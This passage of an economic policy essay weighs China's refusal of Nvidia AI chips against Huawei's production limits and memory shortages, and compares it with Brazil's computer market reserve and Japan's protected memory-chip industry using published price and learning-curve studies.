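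The Council on Foreign Relations had published lower figures in December 2025. Its median case was 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. It also ran a deliberately aggressive case with twice as many chips each year. The 800,000 chips in that case for 2025 were double the highest public estimate and four times the US government's. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is also 800,000, so Huawei seems to have made many more chips than most outsiders expected. The most likely reason is the foreign memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis had thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of HBM, and a larger stockpile would have let it finish more.

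### Huawei's roadmap and the forecast to 2030

Once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Under the model's assumptions, CXMT raises the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output grows roughly eightfold in two years, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to just under a million, which is about 1% of what Nvidia would ship in 2028.

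Between 2026 and 2028, the gap comes to depend less on memory supply and more on the chips themselves. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. More memory would then help Huawei less than better chips would, but better chips need finer manufacturing than SMIC can manage.

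Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants. That would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it got from Chinese plants in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

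Huawei's own plans are more optimistic. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the next chip, the Ascend 960, will be on sale in 2027. CFR expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to beat an H200. When CFR wrote, Huawei had scheduled it for the last quarter of 2027, but the company now says that one version will be ready in the first quarter. Somala and Bye estimate that, under the revised plan, performance will rise sevenfold over two generations, partly because the new designs favour the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers increasingly use. An estimate based on 8-bit speed may therefore slightly understate the performance of Huawei's coming chips.

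But Nvidia is improving too. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. If that forecast is right, Chinese AI chips will fail the first test of lasting capability for the rest of the decade, at least when compared chip for chip.

Huawei does better at connecting chips. It has deployed more than 1,000 systems that each link 384 of its 910Cs, and it plans systems of 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Epoch AI considers connecting chips Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well data moves across its largest systems. Large systems make weak chips more useful, but they also require a great many of them.

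### What extra demand does when supply is short

Chinese makers appear able to sell all the AI chips they produce in 2026. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that buyers had taken the chip's entire supply. Xu said that Huawei supplies as many chips as it can make, has no general plan to expand abroad because it can't meet demand at home, and expects Chinese supply and demand to balance some time after 2029. Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, expects China to have six or seven leading AI laboratories within two years, each wanting a cluster of about 200,000 chips. Those clusters would require about 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, nearly all of Huawei's output for 2026, not counting the chips needed to serve customers.

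In such a market, prices should move before output does. A simple model shows by how much. Let *e* be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and *s* the percentage by which makers raise production. If demand at any given price grows by a factor *g*, then

output grows by g^(s/(s+e)), and price by g^(1/(s+e))

Suppose refusal raises demand for Chinese chips by 30%, and *e* is 1. If makers can hardly expand and *s* is 0.1, output rises by about 2% and price by 27%. If *s* is 1, output and price both rise by 14%. These numbers are invented. The disagreement over refusal is largely about the size of *s*. It is surely very low within a year, because a memory plant takes years to build. Over five years it could be much higher, unless export controls on machinery keep it low.

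The prices are consistent with the low figure. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Iluvatar doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips. Some of these were chips it had meant to use itself, so transferring them didn't increase China's total supply.

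Reuters' sources attribute the price increases to the cost of memory, since Chinese firms pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. That doesn't fully explain why the 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. Huawei describes the chip's memory as a form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to ordinary low-power memory. Ordinary memory may also be more expensive. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* cites the American maker Micron's expectation that the memory market will stay tight beyond 2027. Some of the increase is probably still due to demand for the card exceeding supply.

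Foundry capacity is short as well. In September Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced chip production couldn't keep up with demand, and that Huawei's phones and Ascend chips both draw on it. Huawei has adapted by making its dies smaller. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of dies that escape them falls steeply with size:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the share of dies that work, D the number of defects per unit of area, and A the area of a die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of them work. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 3.3 times as many working ones. Each 950 has two-thirds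 of a 910C's computing power, so Huawei would get roughly twice as much computing power per wafer. CFR read the weaker 950 as a sign of trouble in Chinese factories, and it may be, but it is also a sensible response to that trouble.

All this supports the Institute for Progress's argument that imports would displace very little Chinese production. Chinese makers sold out while China was keeping most H200s from their customers, so letting the H200s in might have left them with unsold chips, but that seems unlikely. Buyers ordered millions of Nvidia's much weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, so they could probably have taken several hundred thousand H200s and still bought all of Huawei's chips. Chinese makers' prices and profits would have been lower, though, and the better arguments for refusal are based on that effect.

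### How refusal might still help

At the prices Reuters reported in September, the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would sell for about 187 billion yuan, or $28 billion. This figure is high because the 950DT price was quoted for a card not yet on sale, and Epoch AI assumes a version with less memory. Still, a price rise of 20,000 yuan on each of 750,000 950PRs is worth 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion, to whoever receives it. If refusal caused at least a quarter of that rise, it brought Huawei and its suppliers over $500 million.

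Most Chinese AI chip companies, including Cambricon, design chips and pay other companies to make them. Higher profits, or a share listing at a high price, let them hire engineers and start new designs, but add to output only when the money reaches a foundry or a memory maker, perhaps as an advance payment for future supply. Some of the money goes to grey-market memory dealers. A designer that expects a protected market is more likely to make an advance payment. China's reversal on the H200 weakened this incentive. The rule that state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips is a firmer promise, because it doesn't depend on case-by-case decisions about one Nvidia product.

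Domestic suppliers have gained orders. CXMT is rapidly expanding its HBM production, and in March 2026 Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, unveiled a machine for bonding chips on top of one another, a technique Huawei hopes will partly make up for SMIC's coarser manufacturing. But American export controls give Chinese companies ample reason to buy from both suppliers. Huawei can't legally buy advanced foreign HBM, so it will take as much of CXMT's as it can get whether or not ByteDance is allowed to import H200s. Some orders also go abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading foreign maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

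Refusal has the best chance of helping soon by improving software, though CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, still needs a lot of work. Blablová and Rahman found that developers of more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had used Western hardware. They date the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, to January 2024, well before China began refusing export-compliant chips. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

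DeepSeek kept working with Huawei after that failure. On 30 September 2026 it published a set of programming tools for Ascend chips and thanked Huawei for technical support. One of the tools lets developers use the same Python interface on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, so they have less code to rewrite when they change chips. Every other company can use the fixes DeepSeek publishes, which is the kind of spillover the infant-industry argument requires. However, the tools also make it easier to switch back to Nvidia, and they don't move a whole model across automatically.

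Liao says the leading laboratories care less about Nvidia's CUDA than they did two years ago. As models have grown more complex, developers have had to write more of their code in newer languages that are less closely tied to Nvidia. Liao works for Huawei, but Nvidia gave the claim some support in August, when it warned investors that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese laboratories and Huawei could improve each other's products, much as Nvidia and its American customers have. But it finds that this has barely begun, and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

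The 950DT should be a harder test of CANN. Xu says early training results are very good and expects many companies to train models on the chip from 2027. If leading developers still do so once they can buy as many H200s as they want, CANN will have become a real competitor. Training on the 950DT for lack of alternatives would show only that engineers can work with the hardware they have.

### The computing power forgone

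The computing power China loses by refusing foreign chips is easier to estimate than the benefit. An H200 has the same peak processing speed as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is 68% of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80% of Chinese production of AI computing power, so the waiting H200s equal about 55% of what all Chinese makers will produce that year.

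These figures probably overstate the Ascends' performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. If the rest of Huawei's range fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 output would equal about 700,000 H100s, and the waiting H200s would equal 86% of that. The H200 also has faster memory than the H100, which isn't counted in the conversion. However, Nvidia's reported sales suggest no more than 240,000 H200s, which would equal 27% of Huawei's output as calculated from specifications.

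The loss is worse because the processors China has kept out also contain memory, which is its main shortage. CFR points out that the H200 contains a type of HBM that the United States won't let China buy separately. Each H200 has six stacks, so 600,000 of them hold 3.6 million. The 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM need only 960,000 stacks.

China may yet let the chips in, so some of this loss is a delay. But the delay still does harm, because newer chips soon outperform these ones and a laboratory can't recover the time lost on this year's experiments.

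Refusal could still leave China with more chips overall if it permanently raised domestic production. If it added 10% to Huawei's output at the 2026 level, China would gain 88,000 H100-equivalents a year and need almost seven years to recover 600,000. If Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, the same 10% would add 1.2 to 1.8 million in that year alone. Supporters of refusal can therefore accept that it has hardly raised output so far and still think it worthwhile. But their case depends on the 10% gain being real, and they have to explain how protection from Nvidia's processors would get more memory plants built when subsidies, a severe shortage and American export controls already encourage Chinese companies to build them.

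### Telling refusal from denial

Production figures can't show whether refusal has raised China's output of AI chips, because China began turning away the H20 and the H200 within weeks of Washington permitting each one. An annual production total for 2025 or 2026 therefore reflects both governments' restrictions. Nvidia says it is hard to offer a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve for wide sale in China.

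Huawei's quoted prices rose between July and September, just as China was relaxing its limits on the H200 and letting in the first deliveries. If H200 imports were taking many customers from Huawei, the increase should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. This is only weak evidence, because the deliveries were too small to have changed the market much.

A better comparison would use the November 2025 rule on state-funded data centres, which doesn't apply to private ones. One could take the rise in Chinese chips at state-funded sites and subtract the rise at similar private sites, which face the same US controls and the same shortage. The result would be informative about software, particularly if engineers at the state-funded sites were moving more work to CANN and fixing more faults. It could badly mislead about output, because when Huawei can't make more chips, those that go to a state-funded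 site are taken from another customer's order. The comparison would then show a large effect even if the rule had added nothing to production.

Finding an effect on output would require looking further up the supply chain, at when CXMT, SMIC and their equipment suppliers decided to expand. Contracts signed before August 2025 can't be a response to refusal. The informative contracts are those that companies signed or enlarged after the customs block in January 2026 and cut or postponed after the permissions in July, when US controls on memory and machinery hadn't changed. Companies seldom publish that much detail about their contracts, but banks and officials in China can see some of them.

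## Brazil's ban on foreign small computers, 1970s to 1992

In the late 1970s Brazil began shutting foreign companies out of its market for small computers, and it kept most of them out until the early 1990s. This is the closest earlier parallel to China's refusal of Nvidia chips. It is easier to interpret than China's case because the US wasn't restricting exports of small computers to Brazil, so the local industry's protection came from Brazilian policy alone. American companies wanted to sell there, and the US government threatened trade reprisals over the ban.

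### How the market reserve worked

The policy, known in Brazil as the market reserve, began with import licensing. According to Zylberberg's *Redefining Brazil's Role in Information and Communication Technology Global Value Chains* (2016), a commission created in 1972 came to control the imported components that every computer maker in the country needed, which gave it power over both foreign and local firms. Its allies included young electronics engineers who had no Brazilian computer company to work for, and the navy, which had bought British warships and disliked relying on Britain for their electronic controls.

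In June 1977, the government refused to let IBM, Burroughs, NCR and other foreign companies make minicomputers in Brazil, and reserved the market for five small, new national firms (Evans, 2017). Minicomputers were much smaller and cheaper than the mainframes that large organisations used. IBM and Burroughs could still build mainframes in Brazil, but the government later extended the market reserve to microcomputers (as personal computers were then called) and a growing list of other devices and parts.

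The National Informatics Law of 1984 gave the reserve a firm legal basis for eight years. A company counted as national only if Brazilians held all its voting shares. According to Tigre and Botelho (1999), in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge*, firms had to develop their own technology in return for protection and couldn't buy it abroad if Brazilian companies could supply it. The law was published and had a known end date, so it gave these firms a much better basis for planning than China's changing instructions on the H200.

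The United States opened a trade case in September 1985 and ruled a year later that the policy unreasonably burdened American commerce. It suspended parts of the case after Brazil promised more flexible enforcement, but President Reagan renewed the complaint in a November 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987). SUNS (1986), a trade news service, reported that the United States threatened reprisals mainly against Brazilian shoes and clothing. Brazil's negotiators defended the law firmly, though according to a US government account released by the CIA, they had "no present intention" of extending the trade restrictions beyond 1992.

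### Fast improvement, measured

The best evidence on the ban's results comes from *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995). An earlier working paper (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) describes the data in detail. The two economists collected the prices of 513 Brazilian-made microcomputer models from lists in the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* from October 1984 to July 1992.

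Raw prices would have been misleading, because a 1990 computer did far more than a 1984 one. Luzio and Greenstein therefore used a *hedonic* method, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price and then asks how prices changed for a machine with the same features. In simplified form:

ln P = a + γₜ + β₁ ln(memory) + β₂ ln(disk capacity) + other features + error

P is the price of a model, and γₜ is the part of the price that depends only on the quarter. This makes e^γₜ, measured against the first quarter, a price index adjusted for performance. The estimate for memory implies that doubling it raised the price by about 28%. If a new model had twice the memory of an old one and cost the same, the index would fall.

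Adjusted prices, measured in Brazilian currency after inflation, fell by 6.6% a quarter until 1990, or about 24% a year, which is fast for any industry. The working paper's dollar index fell by 4.6% a quarter over the same period. However, that index more than quadruples in one quarter of 1988, when the regression estimate behind it rose by only about 9%, and freezes in the official exchange rate distorted the dollar figures. The local-currency index is therefore the safer guide to the pace of improvement.

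Luzio and Greenstein also compared Brazilian and American prices for machines with the same specifications. The table shows their price ratios as the extra amount a Brazilian buyer paid, along with their estimates of the resulting loss.

| Year | Brazilian price above US price | Spending on legal Brazilian machines | Estimated loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 87% | $127 million | $80 million |
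| 1985 | 58% | $384 million | $179 million |
| 1986 | 43% | $746 million | $277 million |
| 1987 | 18% | $644 million | $112 million |
| 1988 | 27% | $279 million | $68 million |

Of these years, only 1984 fits the claim in the working paper's introduction that a similar computer cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil. Brazilian makers narrowed the price gap considerably but lost part of that gain in 1988.

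The study's best-known finding is that Brazilian computers were at least three years, and sometimes five, behind the international frontier in performance for the price. Brazil in 1985 offered roughly what American buyers could get in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag was more than five years, and it then shrank to about four.

This lag is hard to reconcile with the price gaps. If American prices were also falling by 24% a year, a four-year lag would make Brazilian computers three times as expensive as American ones. An 87% premium would correspond to a lag of only 2.3 years, and the 18% premium of 1987 to about seven months. Luzio and Greenstein conclude that foreign makers improved faster than Brazilian ones, which would make the mismatch worse. Tigre and Botelho cite an estimate that microcomputers in Brazil in 1989 cost only 15% more than in England and France, though computers were probably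 more expensive in those countries than in the United States. The estimate of a three-to-five-year lag may therefore be too long. But Brazil was still behind on every one of these measures after more than a decade of protection.

### What buyers lost

The estimated loss to buyers rests on the price gaps, not on the lag in years. The figures in the table follow this formula:

loss = k × S × (1 + k × e/2)

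S is yearly spending on Brazilian machines, k is the fraction by which prices would have fallen if Brazil had allowed imports, and e is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%, which Luzio and Greenstein assumed to be 1.5. Buyers overpaid k × S for the computers they bought. The rest of the loss comes from the additional computers they would have bought at the lower price. In 1984, k was 46.6% and S was $126.5 million, so the loss was about $80 million.

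Over the five years the losses came to $716 million, or 33% of spending. The published version of the study lowered the estimate to almost 20%. Some of the money went to Brazilian manufacturers, so it was not a loss to the country. After subtracting the manufacturers' gains, an economics textbook from Macmillan puts the net cost at $51 million in 1984 and $164 million (0.06% of Brazil's GDP) in 1986.

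That is a small share of the economy, but it doesn't include the effect of expensive computers on the companies that used them. By the end of the 1980s, exporters, especially carmakers and others that relied on computer-controlled machine tools, saw the policy as an obstacle to higher productivity. The restrictions also covered technology and equipment for modernising factories, which was one of Washington's complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*. Chinese AI companies that can't import chips are in a similar position.

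Individuals could often avoid the high prices by buying smuggled computers, which by one estimate made up 65% of the personal computer market in 1991. Large companies and government offices bought Brazilian computers because the authorities could easily raid them. The ban was therefore hardest on the organisations with the most use for computers. Domestic makers also lost to smugglers much of the consumer market that the ban was meant to reserve for them.

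### Why the gap stayed open

Brazilian companies improved quickly largely because the American computers they copied were improving quickly. They took these computers apart and built their own versions, first of 8-bit machines and then of more powerful 16-bit ones. A company that works this way improves whenever the leader does, but it can't begin the next copy until the original is on sale, so it can match the leader's pace for years without catching up.

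The learning curve can be used to estimate roughly how much of the improvement came from within Brazil. Brazilian makers had produced about 170,000 microcomputers by the end of 1984 and 812,000 by the end of 1989, which is 2.3 doublings of cumulative output. At a learning rate of 20% per doubling, a figure taken from memory chips, experience would have cut unit costs by 40%. Adjusted prices fell by 70%. The production data are patchy and the learning rate is a guess, but much of the difference probably came from better foreign chips and designs.

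Those chips were expensive to obtain, and Brazilian parts were often worse value. The rules made computer companies buy from domestic suppliers that faced little competition, and basic parts such as transistors and capacitors cost two to five times the international price. Protecting the suppliers thus raised the computer companies' costs. China has so far avoided the cruder version of this mistake by refusing only finished processors.

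Production was also spread too thinly. The ten leading companies made about 80% of the computers sold legally, and the industry produced 99,000 microcomputers in 1990, so these companies averaged around 8,000 each that year. Companies also replaced their models quickly, which divided these small volumes into shorter production runs. Brazil had too many producers for efficient manufacturing, and restrictions on entering the industry protected them from the competition that could have pushed them.

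The policy also did little to reward original research. Seward writes in a history of the reserve that cloning IBM computers required little or no technological development, and that firms doing serious research often lost out to rivals willing to smuggle parts or copy foreign designs. Foreign companies were reluctant to license their best technology to a market they couldn't enter. AT&T, for instance, refused to license its Unix operating system because it doubted that Brazil would protect its rights, so the Brazilian firm Cobra wrote a compatible system. The engineers must have learned a great deal, but they spent their time reproducing something that users elsewhere could buy.

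### After the market opened

Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised to dismantle the reserve by the end of 1992. Customers put off buying Brazilian machines because they expected better choices soon. Manufacturers cut prices and closed their least efficient lines, and adjusted prices, which had been falling by 6.6% a quarter, began falling by 9.4%. The prospect of competition evidently made prices fall faster than they had under years of protection, though some of the cuts probably came from desperate sellers giving up their margins, and several of those sellers soon collapsed.

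Even then, Brazil didn't move to free trade. A 1991 law let foreigners own up to 49% of the voting shares in a national company, and replaced the reserve with tax breaks for firms that assembled computers locally and spent 5% of their revenue on research. Foreign companies took over most of the industry anyway. Tigre and Botelho report that most Brazilian hardware makers disappeared, sold out to foreign firms or moved into services and distribution. Cobra's share of the computer market fell from 4.6% in 1986 to less than 1% in 1997.

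Three Brazilian manufacturers that survived, Itautec, SID and Procomp, had built their businesses making equipment for banks. Itautec's share of the market rose from 5.2% to 6.3%, and in 1997 it sold more personal computers in Brazil than IBM did. Brazilian banks were unusual customers because they had large branch networks to connect and high inflation made slow payment processing costly. Their suppliers worked closely with them and built systems for Brazilian conditions, so cheaper imported computers could not fully replace those systems.

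It's less clear that these companies needed the reserve. Brazilian banks had been buying computers since 1962 and would have automated their branches anyway. The reserve ensured that much of the work went to local firms, which might otherwise have lost it to IBM. But Itautec also belonged to a group that owned a major bank, and few other computer makers had such a dependable customer.

### The defenders' case

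Supporters of the policy cite the skilled people and organisations it helped develop as much as the computers. Evans (1995), in *Embedded Autonomy*, argues that Brazil built a multibillion-dollar computer industry when most experts in the late 1960s would have thought it impossible. Its companies employed thousands of trained professionals and made internationally competitive banking systems. Evans sees even the return of foreign companies as partly vindicating the policy, because IBM expanded in the 1990s through alliances with local firms that had become worthwhile partners.

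Tigre and Botelho add that tens of thousands of engineers worked on research and development during the reserve. Many of those who lost their jobs went on to start software and service businesses, and their skills helped Brazil adopt the internet quickly. Brazil might well have trained fewer engineers with an open market, since foreign computer companies did most of their research in their home countries. American firms employed seven people per million dollars of sales in the United States but only two in their overseas subsidiaries.

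This is the best argument for the reserve, and the price indices can't refute it because they don't measure what engineers go on to do. But it doesn't settle the matter, because some of those engineers would have found technical work even if Brazil had imported its computers, and cheaper machines would have created other jobs. Luzio and Greenstein suggest that direct subsidies for research might have achieved as much at lower cost. Evans, though sympathetic to the project, thinks Brazil put too much effort into restrictive rules and state-owned production, and that South Korea did better by helping companies that already had broad industrial experience.

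Brazil's record in hardware is poor by the three tests of lasting capability. Its computers became much cheaper relative to American ones between 1984 and 1987, which is some evidence that the gap was narrowing, but they never became competitive, and the estimated lag in years grew until 1990. Most of the manufacturers didn't survive the end of protection, but those in banking automation did, with help from tax incentives. They succeeded more through design and close work with customers than through cheap manufacturing.

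Brazil did worst at producing without foreign inputs, although independence was one of the main aims. Its factories made many of the simpler parts, but its most popular computers were copies of IBM machines built around Intel processors. The United States could have stopped their production by withholding the chips, much as it could have withheld finished computers if Brazil had imported them instead.

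## Japan's protected market for computers and memory chips

Japan also kept foreign computer and chip makers out, but its companies went on to lead the world in memory chips. This makes Japan the best case for protection in the chip industry. Its share of the semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Protection is only one possible cause, because the government also paid for joint research, and Japanese companies could license American technology and sell to American customers.

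### Technology as the price of entry

Until the mid-1970s, Japan limited chip imports with quotas and stopped most foreign companies from opening factories there. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), now METI, also used these restrictions to bargain for technology. IBM had to license its patents to Japanese rivals before it could make computers in Japan.

Texas Instruments asked in 1964 to open chip factories in Japan. *The Appearance of the Second Black Ship* (Shimura, 2016) recounts that MITI delayed its decision for four years because it feared that the Americans would overwhelm Japanese manufacturers. In 1968 it agreed, on condition that Texas Instruments open its patents to Japanese industry and share ownership of the new company equally with Sony for three years. Texas Instruments had some leverage, because it had refused to license its patents to Japanese companies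 and had threatened to seek a US ban on Japanese electronic goods containing chips that infringed them (Flamm, 1993, *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*). Most other American chipmakers stayed shut out.

In 1966, MITI also began a five-year, 10-billion-yen project to build a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). Most of the money went to Hitachi, NEC and a software company. Hitachi and NEC made chips as well as computers, so protecting their computer businesses created demand for Japanese chips.

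### Informal barriers and joint research

Japan removed its formal barriers under American pressure. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says the country fully opened its market to chip imports in 1974, while Flamm writes that Japan phased out its quotas by 1976 and removed its last legal limits on foreign investment in 1980.

Informal protection was harder to remove. As the market opened, MITI often intervened to keep Japanese customers from buying American chips, much as Chinese officials have done with Nvidia's. Foreign chipmakers also complained about the purchasing practices of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the state-owned telephone monopoly. In a 1976 survey that Flamm cites, a microprocessor and its supporting chips cost $150 in Japan and $95 in the United States. This suggests that protection raised the price Japanese buyers paid for the more advanced chips, although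 calculator chips were cheaper in Japan and the survey didn't adjust for differences between products.

While removing the formal barriers, the government spent much more on research. In the mid-1970s, NTT and MITI each started a programme to improve how high-volume computer chips were made, particularly dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and manufacturers now stack it to make HBM. MITI's very large-scale integration (VLSI) project ran from 1976 to 1979 and brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a shared laboratory. It cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*.

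METI calculates that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over the five years from 1983. Not all of that revenue can be counted as a return on the 29 billion yen, because the five companies were large electronics manufacturers in a fast-growing business and would surely have developed new memory chips without the project, though perhaps later or less well.

### What an open market would have meant for the 16K chip

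The 16K DRAM, which stores about 16,000 bits, was the first memory chip Japan exported on a large scale. Flamm reports that by the end of 1979 Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC together had 40% of the American market for it. In *Market Access and International Competition*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) used a simulation to test whether Japanese companies could have exported the chip if American companies had been free to sell in Japan.

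Baldwin and Krugman's evidence that the Japanese market was still closed is indirect. They estimate that American companies supplied 88% of the 16K chips used in the United States and 72% of those used in third countries, but only 13% of those used in Japan. These chips were cheap to ship and similar across companies, so the difference is hard to explain without some sort of barrier. They calculate that the barrier had the same effect as a 26% tariff.

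Their model starts from the fact that most of the chips in an early production run don't work. In 16K production the failure rate was often 95% at first, and it fell as engineers corrected details such as temperature and timing. Each company in the model chooses a capacity of K batches per period and keeps it for the chip's whole commercial life. Its *yield*, the number of working chips per batch, depends on how many batches it has made by time t:

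yield = (K × t)^θ

output = K × yield = K^(1+θ) × t^θ

Baldwin and Krugman set θ, which measures how strongly experience raises the output of working chips, at about 0.39. At that value, doubling a factory's capacity gives a company 2.6 times as many working chips, each 24% cheaper, because the larger factory gains experience faster. A protected home market therefore also helps a company sell abroad. Home sales justify a larger factory, its lower costs win export orders, and those orders justify an even larger one.

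The simulation compares Japan's protected market with an open one, and with a trade war in which Japan and the United States each put a 100% tariff on the other's chips. Baldwin and Krugman count the rest of the world as part of the American market.

| | Japan protected | Japan open | Trade war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average price in the US | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
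| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | over $2 |

When the Japanese market opens in the model, Japanese companies lose sales at home. Their costs then rise and they lose more sales, until none of them finds it worthwhile to make the 16K memory chip. In the model, Japan's exports of the chip therefore depend entirely on protection.

Japan still loses by protecting its chipmakers. Japanese buyers pay more, and the manufacturers only break even, so no profits offset the higher prices. The total benefit to Japanese buyers and producers would have been about 6% higher in an open market. With the model's demand curve, that loss equals roughly 7% of what Japanese buyers spent on the chips. By comparison, Brazilian computer buyers lost the equivalent of 20% to 33% of their spending. Protection also hurt the United States, where the total benefit would have been 11% higher in an open market.

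### How far to trust the simulation

The result that every Japanese company disappears depends on the model's strong economies of scale, which don't fit the real industry very well. If companies competed as economists usually assume, only two could have broken even, but nine had sizeable shares of the market. To make room for nine, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume companies held back sales to protect the price. In the model, each American company behaves as if selling one more chip would raise total market sales by nearly four, and each Japanese company selling in the United States behaves as if the increase would be more than seven. Baldwin and Krugman concede that these numbers are not very plausible, and that their results would be much less striking with weaker economies of scale.

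The market shares are also doubtful. Baldwin and Krugman had no direct figures for where companies sold their 16K chips, so they inferred them from trade in all integrated circuits. They estimated that Japanese companies had 12% of the American market over the chip's life, but Flamm reports 40% for just three of them in 1979. If the true share was well above 12%, bad data may explain why Japanese exporters are strangely cautious in the model. Companies that sold so well in an open market may also have needed less protection at home than the model implies.

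Models of this kind can be very sensitive to their assumptions. Krishna, Swagel and Hogan, in *The Nonoptimality of Optimal Trade Policies*, tested similar models of the American car industry and found that changing a model's specification could switch the best policy from a tax to a subsidy. Baldwin and Krugman's simulation is therefore good evidence that a closed home market can determine who exports a chip, but much weaker evidence that it did in this case.

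The finding that Japan lost is also uncertain, because the model treats the 16K chip in isolation. It leaves out anything the chip's makers learned that helped them with later chips, and anything other Japanese companies learned from them. The estimated loss is small enough that fairly modest benefits of either kind would turn it into a gain.

### How much learning stays at home

The best evidence on those benefits comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used quarterly figures on shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM from the 4K to the 16-megabit chip. Companies don't publish their unit costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They then estimated how costs fell with a company's experience, which they defined as

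experience = own output + α × other domestic output + γ × foreign output

where every output is cumulative. If all learning stayed inside the company, α and γ would both be zero. If it spread freely within a country but stopped at the border, α would be one and γ zero.

Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as it did when another company made one, and the other company's nationality made no clear difference (the estimates of α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32). Baldwin and Krugman assumed a similar speed of learning, equivalent to 18% per doubling of output, but they also assumed that none of what a company learned in production reached its rivals.

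Spillovers of this size greatly reduce how much protection can lower a company's costs. If others' output counts at 0.3, a company with 10% of the world's cumulative output has experience of 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37. If protection gives it another 10% of world output that foreign companies would otherwise have made, its experience rises to 20 + 0.3 × 80, or 44, and its unit cost falls by about 5%. Without spillovers, its experience would have doubled and its unit cost would have fallen by 20%. The protected company gains less because it was already learning from its rivals. Those rivals also continue to learn from it, so Irwin and Klenow describe a subsidy to domestic chipmakers as partly an international public good.

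The size of the spillovers is less certain than the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow's more rigorous method gave very imprecise estimates of the spillovers, and the simpler method behind the averages above probably overstates them. The data showed that Japanese companies learned no faster from their own production than companies elsewhere did, but not whether they learned more from one another.

Irwin and Klenow also couldn't tell whether the knowledge spread through joint ventures, engineers who changed jobs, or some other route. A government or company can restrict both joint ventures and job moves. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied chip manufacturers from 2004 to 2019 and found a similar learning rate of about 22% and, again, large spillovers across borders. They stress that these spillovers depend on companies choosing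 to share what they know, and that companies can cut off particular countries.

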